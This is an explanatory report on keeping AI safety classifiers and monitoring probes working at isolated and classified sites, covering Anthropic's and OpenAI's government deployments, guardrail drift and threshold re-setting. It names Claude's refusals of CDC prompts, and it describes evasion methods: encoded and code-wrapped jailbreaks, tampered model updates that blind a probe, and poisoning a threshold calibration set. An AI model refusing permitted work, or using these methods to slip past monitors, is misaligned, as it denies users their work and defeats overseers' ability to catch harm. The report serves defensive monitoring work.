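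Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that once Claude is running in classified systems, the company cannot access the model, see how anyone uses it or shut it down. It said it also "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems", and that it can influence the model only before the Department puts it into operation.

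*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a parallel case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives more detail. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. It cannot block a request or change an answer, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The judge does not say who can read them or whether anyone does.

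The monitor never blocks anything, so it gives users no wrong refusals to complain about. Its false alarms, like its misses, stay hidden unless someone with access to the network compares the scores with the prompts.

Users do notice when Claude itself refuses a request because of its training. In 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Anthropic said that, outside the contract negotiations, its government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance. That feedback is good evidence that Claude was useful to them, but poor evidence about whether it was misused.

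Part of the feedback loop remains, under the Department's control. Claude does not change once deployed, so Anthropic improves it by training a replacement. The Department and the companies that host Claude then test the new model on prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. It responds to the Department's feedback and requests, so it can fix a weakness that officials notice and choose to report.

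Anthropic had an obvious interest in telling the courts that it had no control over Claude, but the government had strong reason to prove otherwise, and few vendors' statements about their own telemetry have been tested by such a hostile party. The government produced no evidence of a back door, and by August it had backed away from the claim. The California judge treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

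### When the customer sees updates as the threat

In his memo against Anthropic, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael warned of "drift", arguing that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Vendors use new data to improve their classifiers, but to a military commander this may mean that an outside company can change a system soldiers depend on.

That concern is reasonable even though Michael was wrong about Anthropic's access. A channel that lets a vendor install a better classifier at any time could also deliver a faulty or malicious one. Testing each new version before use reduces this risk, and the Department already does this with Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government did not explain in its record why such tests would fail to catch drift or hidden biases.

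Isolation does not make the model more predictable. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas asked the lawyers to set aside the kill switch and consider a concern that remained without it: "The model is unpredictable." Keeping Anthropic out removes the risk that it will interfere, but it also prevents the people who know the model best from seeing its surprising behaviour. The Department would have to find and interpret that behaviour itself.

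The courts have split over the designations. The California judge ruled largely for Anthropic in August. In September the Washington court upheld a separate designation under another law. Katsas's opinion left it to the Secretary of War to balance the risks of new technology. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a litigation database's record of the case, shows a request for rehearing in October and lists the case as ongoing in November. According to the record, the Department began removing Claude from its systems after the designation.

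### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work a day after the Department moved against Anthropic, and the arrangement OpenAI describes is nearly the opposite. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", meaning the classifiers and other protections around its models. It expects this control to let it independently verify that the Department respects limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Security-cleared engineers are to work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are to help improve the systems over time.

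If the agreement works this way, OpenAI could run the whole feedback loop inside the classified network. A cleared researcher could read an exchange that the classifier missed, label it, add it to the training data and install a corrected version. The Anthropic and OpenAI deployments would then be at opposite ends of the table, even though both serve the same department on classified systems. Secrecy rules restrict who may see the data, but whether the vendor's cleared staff may see it depends on the contract.

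There is little public evidence for OpenAI's account. The contract passages it has released cover what the Department may do with the models. Neither they nor a March addition that tightened the limits on surveillance mention classifiers, logs or what OpenAI's staff may see. Having cleared staff "in the loop" could mean that they read flagged prompts, or only that they answer the Department's questions. Without access to at least some prompts, OpenAI could update its classifiers but could not tell whether the updates suited the Department's traffic.

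The two companies have also criticised each other's safeguards. OpenAI said that other labs had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The California order supports this description of Claude Gov, since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its policy there. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. No court has examined OpenAI's arrangement as closely as Anthropic's, so it is hard to say whether he was right.

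The Department's wishes may push the classifiers toward refusing less. Records from a lawsuit by The Intercept show that it wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says the signed contract does not include the phrase, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). That contract is not known to be the one for classified work. Still, the request suggests that a military customer is most likely to report mistaken refusals. If OpenAI got most of its labels from such complaints, each round of retraining would tend to make the classifier more permissive, because the training data would contain few examples of harmful content it missed.

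### Can lessons leave a classified network?

Anthropic learns only what the Department tells it, so it has little to pass on to its other customers. OpenAI's cleared staff might learn a great deal, but the company has not said what information they may take out.

The prompts would normally have to stay inside the deployment. A classifier trained on them might have to stay too, because trained models can sometimes reveal parts of their training data. OpenAI would then need one version for the Department and another for everyone else, and improvements to the Department's version would not reach other users.

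A general description of an attack would be easier to release. Staff might report, for example, that someone is hiding instructions in scanned forms, and colleagues outside could write their own examples and train on those. Experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest that a few good examples may be enough. But people with security clearances cannot decide for themselves what is safe to disclose, and the Department might object for a reason unrelated to the prompts. If a foreign intelligence service were behind the attack, publishing a defence could reveal that the Department had detected it.

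OpenAI says the Department plans a working group with leading AI labs, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. The group could pass on such warnings, although OpenAI describes it only as a forum on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security.

Improvements can enter a classified network much more easily than data can leave it. A vendor can train a classifier on attacks against its commercial customers and then offer it to the Department, whose data does not have to leave the network.

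### Who updates an air-gapped product?

With commercial products for isolated sites, the customer takes over improving the model. In June 2026 Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers, launched a system that runs NVIDIA's Nemotron models in air-gapped US agencies. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports that agencies can train the models on their own data, own the results and keep refining them with feedback from live operations. Palantir's software manages deployment and controls which data the models may use, and the companies promise that its operation can be fully audited.

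An agency with this system has everything in the table that a vendor lacks at an air-gapped site. It holds the prompts, its staff can label them, and it can test a new version on real traffic. However, it lacks the experience of other agencies.

The companies' description, as Mitchell reports it, covers how the main model is improved but not who updates the safety classifier. Yet each retrained model may need a new probe. A separate text classifier will keep running, but the agency's earlier test results may no longer hold, because the retrained model may answer harmful requests that the old one refused. An agency that updates its model every month would also need to retest its safeguards every month, and it would need staff who know how.

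NVIDIA argues that independent researchers can examine open models and find weaknesses that a single organisation might miss. An isolated agency can then receive warnings without letting anyone see its data. However, the researchers can test only the public model, and the agency's customised version may behave differently.

Other companies sell to the same market. Google Distributed Cloud can run Gemini models on disconnected hardware, and the French lab Mistral licenses models that customers run on their own machines. Before signing with either, a site should find out whether the supplier will keep supplying updated safeguards and whether anyone will check them against the site's own traffic.

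## How a classifier fails when nobody corrects it

A classifier that receives no corrections stays as it was when the vendor released it, but it can become less accurate as conditions around it change. Attackers can put familiar requests into new forms. People can ask for help with kinds of harm that the training data didn't cover. A site's staff can start asking different harmless questions. The operator can also replace the main model.

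An isolated site is poorly equipped to handle new attacks and new kinds of harm, because these will often appear elsewhere first and nobody will tell the site's operators. It can handle changes in its harmless traffic or its main model better, because these happen inside the site and it has the data needed to detect them.

### Familiar harm in a new form

The toll-road operator Transurban replaced a menu-based customer-service assistant with one built on a language model. The old assistant could give only replies that staff had written, so it could not produce an unsafe one. The new assistant accepts any text and needs a guardrail. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested how well an existing guardrail, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, handled attacks absent from its training data. They disguised each of 100 harmful plain-English requests in three ways, without changing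 what it asked for.

| Form of the request | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Plain English | 72% |
| Wrapped in a template | 50% |
| Embedded in computer code | 20% |
| Encoded as a string of characters | 12% |

The guardrail missed 88 in every 100 encoded requests, but an operator who had tested it only on plain requests would have expected it to miss 28.

The test used only one attack of each type, so it shows how far performance can fall but not how far it falls on a typical attack. It also measured only the guardrail, and a disguised request does no damage if the main model can't understand it or refuses to answer.

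Guardrails often recovered quickly once they had examples of an attack. When Yang and colleagues updated Llama Guard on one disguised prompt at a time, it reached its best performance on a new attack after a median of 4 prompts. Their own, much smaller guardrail needed a median of 2. Adapting to encoded requests and requests translated into Zulu took longer, and performance on them sometimes levelled off lower. An isolated site could make such an update itself, but only after someone there had recognised the attack.

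Attacks that people write and share tend to change more gradually. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and left it unchanged for the next nine months. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, a large relative increase, but it still caught more than nine in ten.

A year of good results against gradually changing attacks is weak evidence of how a classifier will handle a new technique. Piet and colleagues also tested two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from their data. Even the detector that they retrained every week caught only 10% of the prompts that drew harmful answers for one kind and 14% for the other.

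Small classifiers may depend most on updates. Piet and colleagues tested two jailbreak detectors, one about a third the size of the other, at a 1% false-positive rate. Without retraining, the larger one caught 98.0% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the smaller one caught 93.5%. With weekly retraining on human labels, they caught 99.8% and 99.7%. Isolated sites must run classifiers on their own hardware, so they often have reason to choose small ones, and they are also the least likely to receive weekly updates.

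### A harm missing from the training data

Other classifiers have had gaps similar to Sangfor's early trouble with gambling requests. *YouthSafe* (2025) tested general-purpose guardrails, including Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation classifier, on conversations with young people. In several of the study's eleven risk categories, every existing guardrail consistently failed to detect unsafe exchanges. The guardrails did better on physical aggression and impersonation, where the language is often more explicit.

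The problem may arise partly because classifiers depend on explicit language. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a classifier that highlights the words behind each verdict. On one test set, hiding the word it rated most unsafe in each prompt reduced its F1 score from 87.8 to 66.1, and hiding the top three reduced it to 37.8. Some of that drop is legitimate, because a request without its harmful words may no longer be harmful. But a classifier that relies so heavily on a few words will struggle with a new kind of harm that people describe in ordinary language.

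But the same paper also reports that the classifier remained robust on categories of harm absent from its training data. A new kind of harm is probably hardest to catch when it has little in common with the old ones. A new type of fraud may share vocabulary and aims with frauds in the training data, but the false territorial claims that Sangfor's customers needed to block resemble ordinary statements about geography.

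Sometimes a category is new only because the rules have changed. Ming and colleagues include newly regulated content among the gaps that a guardrail has to close. Even if a bank sends its classifier's vendor no data, its compliance staff may know about a new rule before the vendor does. They still need a way to update the classifier themselves or a vendor that will do it for them.

### New harmless questions

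A false-positive rate describes a classifier and its traffic together. If the traffic changes, so can the rate, even if nobody attacks the system.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports an extreme case, an experiment in which all the harmless examples in a guardrail's training data contained an alarming word, as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program does. The guardrail had seen no ordinary harmless text, and it gave 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts a score near the maximum of 1. Keeping false alarms down required a threshold of 0.9995, at which the guardrail caught only 40% of harmful prompts, and 18% on outside test data.

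Adding ordinary harmless prompts to the training data fixed the problem, but those prompts had to resemble the ones used to set the thresholds. An earlier version of the experiment took the two sets from different public chat collections. Every threshold rose above 0.99, and one of the retrained guardrails did worse than the original. If two collections of everyday chat differ that much, the text a vendor treats as harmless could be a poor match for the harmless text that a poisons unit or a fraud team handles.

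A site can cause the same problem by changing what it does. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then tested them on 250 safe prompts chosen because they sound dangerous. One probe flagged 5.3% of these. Suppose a hospital using that probe sends 10,000 harmless prompts a day and gets 100 false alarms. If it opens a toxicology service and 2,000 of its daily prompts become safe questions that sound dangerous, it would get about 186.

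The hospital could get back to 100 by raising the threshold, but that would lower recall. Retraining on the new harmless questions would avoid this, but the vendor can't do it without examples of them.

### A new model under an old probe

A new main model needs a new probe, but a site without labelled data or suitable staff may keep the old one. Several researchers have studied what happens when an old probe is used with a new model.

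Researchers often measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, not on the threshold for flagging them.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes on two open-weight models before and after twelve kinds of update. Compressing a model to save memory lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. The probes that detect personal information degraded most, especially after the model was fine-tuned to remove such information. A hospital that tuned its model to protect patients' privacy could therefore weaken the probe meant to catch leaks.

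Duan also found that the information the probes rely on usually survives fine-tuning but is encoded differently in the model's activations. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones, without using labels, restored ranking quality in all 111 cases that needed repair.

However, good ranking does not guarantee a good threshold. Shire and Kim tested this by freezing each probe and its threshold, replacing the model, and running the same prompts again. They ran 18 tests, each pairing a model update with a set of prompts, across 16 updates between publicly available models.

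In the worst case, moving from the base version of Mistral-7B to the instruction-tuned version raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. At a site with 10,000 harmless prompts a day, false alarms would rise from 101 to 1,512. If a reviewer spent a minute on each, the daily work would grow from under two hours to about 25 hours. Yet the AUROC barely changed, falling from 0.917 to 0.911.

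Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so 1% of them exceed it. A new model then raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations. The threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC do not change.

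Real updates also changed the spread of the scores. In 57 of 63 tests, Shire and Kim could account for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 using only the average and spread of the scores for harmless inputs.

The researchers counted a threshold as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In their first group of nine cells, which mostly compared base models with instruction-following versions, the rate at least doubled in eight. In the second group, it at least doubled in two cells and fell by at least half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.

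An isolated site's most likely change is to replace one instruction-following model with a newer release, and four cells in the second group tested this. The false-positive rate stayed within the limits in two cells, more than doubled in one and fell by more than 90% in the other. Four cases are too few to show how common the problem is, but they justify a check after every update.

The drop in false alarms was the most dangerous result. After an update from one release of Mistral-7B-Instruct to the next, the probe's false-positive rate fell to about an eighteenth of what it had been, and its recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. A site that had been getting 100 false alarms a day would get five or six. Staff might well see the new model as an improvement, even though the probe would now miss about 64 of every 100 harmful prompts instead of about 26. In the ten cells where false alarms at least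 doubled, recall went up.

An average can also hide a problem with one kind of prompt. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the overall false-positive rate rose by only about 17%, but the probe flagged safe prompts that sound dangerous more than twice as often as before. That increase would matter more to a toxicology service than to most users.

These tests used models of up to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. Other work suggests that ranking can also fail. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated small shifts in the representations that a safety classifier reads. Performance collapsed once the shift reached 1% to 2%, while the classifier's confidence stayed high. They recommend retraining with every model update and argue that their simulation probably understates the real danger. Shire and Kim, by contrast,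 found that ranking survived almost intact in all 18 cells, but in either case a probe's confidence is not evidence that it still works.

### Re-setting the threshold

Shire and Kim's method for correcting a shifted threshold needs no new labels and no help from the vendor. The site keeps 1,000 harmless prompts from when it first set the threshold. After an update, it runs them through the new model, scores them with the old probe, and picks a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In all nine cells of the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%.

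The same stored prompts can show whether a repair is necessary. If T is the old threshold, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores under the new model, the estimated false-positive rate is

1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Shire and Kim compared this estimate before and after each update and raised an alarm if it had doubled or halved. Across the layers of the models in the first group, the check caught 92% of damaged thresholds and cleared 90% of undamaged ones. A check based on AUROC caught 2% of the damaged ones. Simply counting how many stored prompts exceeded the old threshold worked about as well as the formula, with 94% caught and 89% cleared.

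Re-setting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily recall. After the worst Mistral update, it left recall at 35%, compared with 40% before the update. By contrast, Shire and Kim found that Duan's mapping preserved ranking but often left the false-positive rate well off target, so a site that uses the mapping should still check its threshold.

The site must also keep the text of the prompts, because it can't run stored scores through a new model. In a hospital, that text may contain patients' details, but the hospital can store it under the same protection as its other records without showing it to the vendor. The prompts should come from the traffic that the classifier screens, so a hospital that has opened a toxicology service needs a new set.

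The stored set must contain no harmful prompts that score highly. With 1,000 prompts and a false-positive limit of 1%, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. If ten harmful prompts with very high scores get into the set, they become the ten highest-scoring prompts, and the threshold rises above the score of every harmless prompt. When Shire and Kim planted ten such prompts, recall fell to between 0.6% and 1.7%. The false-positive rate would then be close to zero, so users would have few if any wrongly flagged prompts to complain about.

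Using unreviewed live traffic instead of a stored set may avoid keeping sensitive text, but it can lower recall when attacks become more common. One such method flags the same share of traffic after an update as before, so it raises the threshold if attacks increase at the same time. In Shire and Kim's tests, recall fell to between 20% and 32% when the harmful share of traffic rose from 1% to 5%.

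### Why falling recall is hard to notice

Stored harmless prompts can't show how many harmful ones get through. Shire and Kim demonstrated this by tampering with model updates to hide one category of harm from a probe. For one of three categories, the tampering worked in three of five attempts, lowering recall in that category by at least 10 percentage points while AUROC and the estimated false-positive rate looked normal. A test with labelled harmful prompts from the same category exposed all of these cases, but the researchers designed it after seeing the attack.

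A site therefore needs labelled attacks to measure recall, and a few will not be enough. If recall falls from 90% to 70%, the expected number of misses rises from 2 to 6 with 20 labelled attacks, but only from 0.5 to 1.5 with 5. The table shows how well a simple alarm would work in each case, assuming that the classifier catches or misses each attack independently.

| | 20 attacks | 5 attacks |
|---|---|---|
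| Expected misses at 90% recall | 2 | 0.5 |
| Expected misses at 70% recall | 6 | 1.5 |
| Number of misses that triggers the alarm | 5 | 2 |
| Chance of an alarm if recall is still 90% | 4% | 8% |
| Chance of an alarm if recall is 70% | 76% | 47% |

With 5 attacks, the alarm would miss the fall more often than not, and with 20 it would still miss it about one time in four. A jump from 101 false alarms a day to 1,512 would be obvious within hours.

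Collecting attacks from live traffic takes a lot of work. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 randomly chosen prompts, flagged or not, to find 20 attacks.

A site can keep a set of known attacks and rerun it after each update. This detects damage from a new main model well, but it can't detect a new form of attack. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of familiar attacks and none of a new type, and the new type grows to a fifth of all attacks. Real recall falls to 72%, while the stored test still shows 90%. To measure the drop, the site would have to add examples of the new type to the test, but it may never have recognised any in its own traffic.

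### What antivirus software loses offline

Antivirus companies have served offline customers for much longer than AI vendors have. Their products also classify inputs as harmful or harmless, and many query the vendor's cloud when they scan a file. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) compared how well 20 consumer products detected 10,000 malicious files with and without an internet connection.

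| Product | Detected offline | Detected online |
|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| ESET | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% |

On average, losing the connection raised the share of missed files from 3.2% to 8.8%, but the effect varied greatly between products. McAfee and F-Secure performed almost equally online, but McAfee missed ten times as many files as F-Secure when both were offline. A customer who will run a product offline should therefore ask for its offline results. AV-Comparatives warns that false alarms can also increase, because an offline product can't check the vendor's cloud list of files known to be safe.

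These figures measure only the effect of losing cloud lookups. Every product had its latest updates when the test began in March, a month after the testers stopped collecting files, and the vendors had continued to learn from their other customers. The test doesn't show how a product would perform after a year without updates, or how good the updates would be if many customers stopped sending data.

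The comparison could overstate or understate the loss for AI. A safety classifier that runs entirely on the customer's machines makes no cloud lookups, so it may lose nothing on its first day offline, but it could fall far behind over the following year. A threat found only at isolated sites would also be unlikely to appear in the test, because AV-Comparatives consulted telemetry to choose malware that was common among users.

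Some products lose whole features when they go offline. Trend Micro's *Configure agents that have no internet access* lists five anti-malware functions that are unavailable on isolated machines, including behaviour monitoring and predictive machine learning. These functions can help against malware that nobody has catalogued yet. Isolated customers have to rely more on lists of known threats, and Trend Micro tells them to plan to update those lists regularly.

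Kaspersky's ordinary cloud service collects threat data from millions of users, with personal details removed, and can use it to protect other users within minutes. *Private cloud for isolated infrastructures* describes the local copy that Kaspersky offers isolated customers, called Kaspersky Private Security Network, which runs on servers inside the customer's own network. Security software on the site's computers queries those servers, and no data leaves the site.

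The strictest version works like a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. According to Kaspersky's *Classified data and security*, updates go first to a server in the customer's open network and from there into the closed one. At a completely isolated site, staff carry them in on removable drives.

This design largely keeps the site's protection from going stale, at least against known threats. It doesn't help Kaspersky learn from the site, which is tolerable while millions of other users contribute data. If everyone switched to the one-way version, Kaspersky would have much less to put in the updates.

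An AI vendor could send out new classifiers in the same way, but its customers would gain less from one another's data. A malicious file is usually malicious wherever it turns up, so a list of known malicious files is as useful to a bank as to a hospital. But whether a prompt is harmful can depend on who is asking and why. Updates based on other customers' traffic could help a hospital's classifier detect new jailbreaks, but they would contain few examples of the questions its pharmacists ask.

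### The gap in the vendor's data

When specialised customers stop sharing data, a vendor's error figures can improve even though its classifier hasn't changed. Suppose hospitals send 10% of all harmless prompts, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of theirs and 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is 0.95%. If the hospitals move offline, the rate the vendor measures falls to 0.5%.

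In general, the error in the vendor's estimate is

h × (e₁ − e₂)

where h is the hidden share of traffic, e₁ is the error rate in the traffic that the vendor can see and e₂ is the rate in the traffic that it can't. Here that is 0.1 × (0.5 − 5), or −0.45 percentage points. Collecting more data from the remaining customers makes the 0.5% more precise but brings it no closer to 0.95%.

The vendor may then act on the misleading figure. If it aims for a false-positive rate of 1%, it now seems to have room to lower the threshold and catch more attacks. Doing so would benefit the customers whose data it can see but cause more false alarms in hospitals that install the new version. Retraining has a similar effect, because mistakes on hospital prompts no longer count against a new classifier.

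The bias can also make a vendor too cautious. If hospital staff rarely attempt attacks, losing their traffic means that attacks make up a larger share of what the vendor still sees. The vendor might then accept more false alarms than a hospital would choose.

The size of these effects is hard to estimate because the vendor has lost the data needed to measure them. Tests across different fields show that one overall figure can hide large differences. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test set based on the safety policies of several domains, found that guardrails' performance varied substantially between categories of risk. On its social media prompts, they caught an average of only 48% of harmful inputs. They were also easier to fool on less severe categories than on the most serious ones, possibly because developers had trained them less thoroughly on the less severe ones.

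Test sets like this let a vendor find some of a classifier's weaknesses without reading any customer's prompts. They represent harms written into a policy better than they represent a hospital's ordinary work. Patients want their medical questions to stay private, and they also want a classifier that doesn't block their pharmacist.

If some hospitals still share data, the vendor can give that data extra weight to make up for the missing hospitals. If 5 of 50 hospitals contribute, the vendor could count each of their prompts ten times. This works only to the extent that those five resemble the other 45. If every children's hospital has gone offline, the vendor cannot learn how its classifier treats questions about children's doses by reweighting the remaining data.

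## Maintaining a classifier inside an isolated site

The operators of an isolated site can read the prompts that the vendor can't, and they can bring in software even when no data may leave the site. They have to adopt the vendor's new versions safely and find for themselves the errors that the classifier makes only on their own traffic.

### Bringing an update in

Before releasing an update, the vendor computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the file) and signs it with a secret key. Someone at the site downloads the update on a connected machine, scans it for malware and carries it in on a drive. Software inside the site recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature using the vendor's public key, which the site already holds. The check fails if even one byte of the file has changed since the vendor signed it.

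A valid signature shows who released an update, but not whether the classifier will work well at this site. An offline machine can't check whether the vendor has since withdrawn that version, so whoever carries the update in should also bring the vendor's latest list of withdrawn versions.

The site then runs the new classifier on local traffic in shadow mode, as Uber does, while still acting on the old one's verdicts. In the earlier example, the new version raised 500 flags instead of 690, and the vendor couldn't tell whether it had dropped false alarms or correct flags. Staff at the site can find out by reading the prompts on which the two versions disagree. Reading 190 prompts at a minute each would take about three hours.

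Comparing a new version of the classifier with the current one on live traffic isn't enough, because both may let the same attack through. Pal and colleagues describe three sets of test prompts used at Uber: clear-cut cases that every version should get right, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and a sample from live traffic. A new version has to reach preset scores on all three, and a human reviewer has to approve it. An isolated site can build similar sets from its own records and add attacks from public collections.

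If the new version performs badly after adoption, the site goes back to the old one. Going back is quick only if staff have kept the old classifier together with its threshold and, for a probe, the main model it was built for.

### Days instead of hours

Sangfor usually needs about 16 hours' work to close a new threat. Ming and colleagues say that the pace now depends on how fast threats surface and how long release review takes, rather than on engineering. An isolated site must also wait for its next transfer and run its own tests. The table assumes that a vendor releases fixes at Sangfor's rate of 14 in three months, evenly spaced, and that the site tests each delivery for five days.

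| Transfers | Average wait for a transfer | Average delay with testing | Released fixes not yet in use, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 8.5 days | 1.3 |
| Monthly | 15 days | 20 days | 3.1 |
| Quarterly | 45 days | 50 days | 7.7 |

With weekly transfers, most of the delay comes from testing, so a site that wants urgent fixes faster should look for ways to test them sooner.

The delay matters less where few people can reach the system. A stranger on the internet can't send prompts to an air-gapped model, so an attack has to come from someone inside or from a document that someone brings in. A bank that hosts its own customer-service assistant lacks this protection because its customers can send it prompts.

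### Auditing what the classifier allowed

To find misses, staff have to read prompts that the classifier didn't flag. Suppose that 0.1% of unflagged prompts are misses and that staff read 1,000 unflagged prompts chosen at random. They will find one miss on average, but the chance of finding none is

(1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

More than a third of such audits would therefore find no misses. A site whose audit finds none can still be fairly confident that its true miss rate is below 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of finding none would be only 5%. But at a site that handles 10,000 prompts a day, a miss rate of 0.3% would mean about 30 misses a day.

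Staff would have to read about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss at the 0.1% rate, which would take 50 hours at a minute each. The true rate may well be lower. In the earlier example based on Microsoft's error rates, 19 of 99,310 unflagged prompts were misses. At that rate, staff would have to read about 15,700 prompts for the same chance, which would take more than six weeks of full-time work.

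Staff can find more misses by reading the unflagged prompts with the highest scores, where misses are more likely. If the top 2% contain half of all misses, 1,000 prompts from that group would contain about 25 misses, compared with one in a random sample of the same size. This won't find attacks that the classifier confidently scores as harmless, so part of the sample should stay random.

A model too slow to screen prompts live can also help staff review them later. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) timed several guardrails on a single graphics processor, and a small general-purpose model that reasons in writing averaged 8.4 seconds per conversation. Few users would wait that long, but the model could recheck a day's 10,000 prompts in about 23 hours, and staff could concentrate on the ones where it disagreed with the classifier.

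### Staff reports and practice attacks

User reports work at least as well inside an isolated site as they do for a vendor. If the classifier blocks a pharmacist's question, the pharmacist can explain the question directly to the person who will change the rule. As elsewhere, most reports will be about content that was wrongly flagged.

Local staff can run red-team exercises to find attacks that the classifier misses. Their advantage is knowing which documents the assistant reads and what it can do with the site's records, but they have much less time than the professionals who tested Anthropic's classifiers. An afternoon's exercise that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, though staff can add any successful attack directly to the stored test set.

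### Changing the rules without retraining

Most classifiers learn a fixed list of harms during training. A policy-reading classifier receives the rules as text each time it runs, so a site can change them by editing a document. In October 2025, OpenAI released one called gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download in two sizes, 120b and 20b. It takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about whether the content breaks the policy, and returns a label with its reasoning. A hospital could add a line permitting pharmacists to ask about lethal doses, and the new rule would apply from the next request.

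Policy updates written as prompts suit an air-gapped site well. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released a set of safety policies for teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. A site could carry in such an update as a few pages of text, and its staff could read exactly what would change, which they can't do with new model weights.

The accuracy of gpt-oss-safeguard is moderate. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), testers gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. The large version was correct 46.3% of the time and the small one 43.6%, slightly ahead of GPT-5 (43.2%) but behind OpenAI's internal tool (52.2%). On ToxicChat, a public test of chatbot queries, both versions had an F1 of just under 80. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of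 good labels can still do better. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model where developers have too few examples to train on and quality matters more than speed, as is the case at many isolated sites.

Models have much more trouble with complicated policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name exactly the rules that a conversation had broken. The table shows how often they got the whole set right.

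| | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | Rules in an invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

This is a harsher standard than most sites need, since a guardrail can block the right conversation without identifying all six or so rules the conversation broke. The jump from 2.0% to 42.3% is still useful to anyone writing a policy. The model can judge most rules individually but can't combine them, so a site should write short, independent rules or check them separately. Separate checks take more work, though. The policies with exceptions averaged 29 rules, which means an average of 29 calls per conversation, and the researchers had already worked out which context each rule needed.

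Models also tended to apply an exception because a phrase in the conversation resembled the exception's condition. If a hospital's policy makes an exception for pharmacists, the model might therefore let through a prompt that only mentions a pharmacist.

Editing a policy doesn't always change a classifier's verdict when it should. Li and colleagues took conversations that broke a policy and deleted only the rules that were broken, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail built to read policies, changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model half the size, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Reordering the rules also cut DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

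That experiment did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, but the result is a reason to test every edit. The hospital should check that the classifier now allows pharmacists' questions about lethal doses and still blocks requests the edit wasn't meant to permit.

### What reading a policy costs

Classifiers take far longer when they write out their reasoning. In Li and colleagues' tests, a general-purpose model took 0.24 seconds per conversation when it answered directly and 8.4 seconds when it wrote out its reasoning. Their guardrail, LPG, replaces most of the written reasoning with ten internal steps and takes 0.75 seconds.

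OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning tool examines, and the tool sometimes finishes after the user has received a reply. Even so, Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the company's total computing in recent launches.

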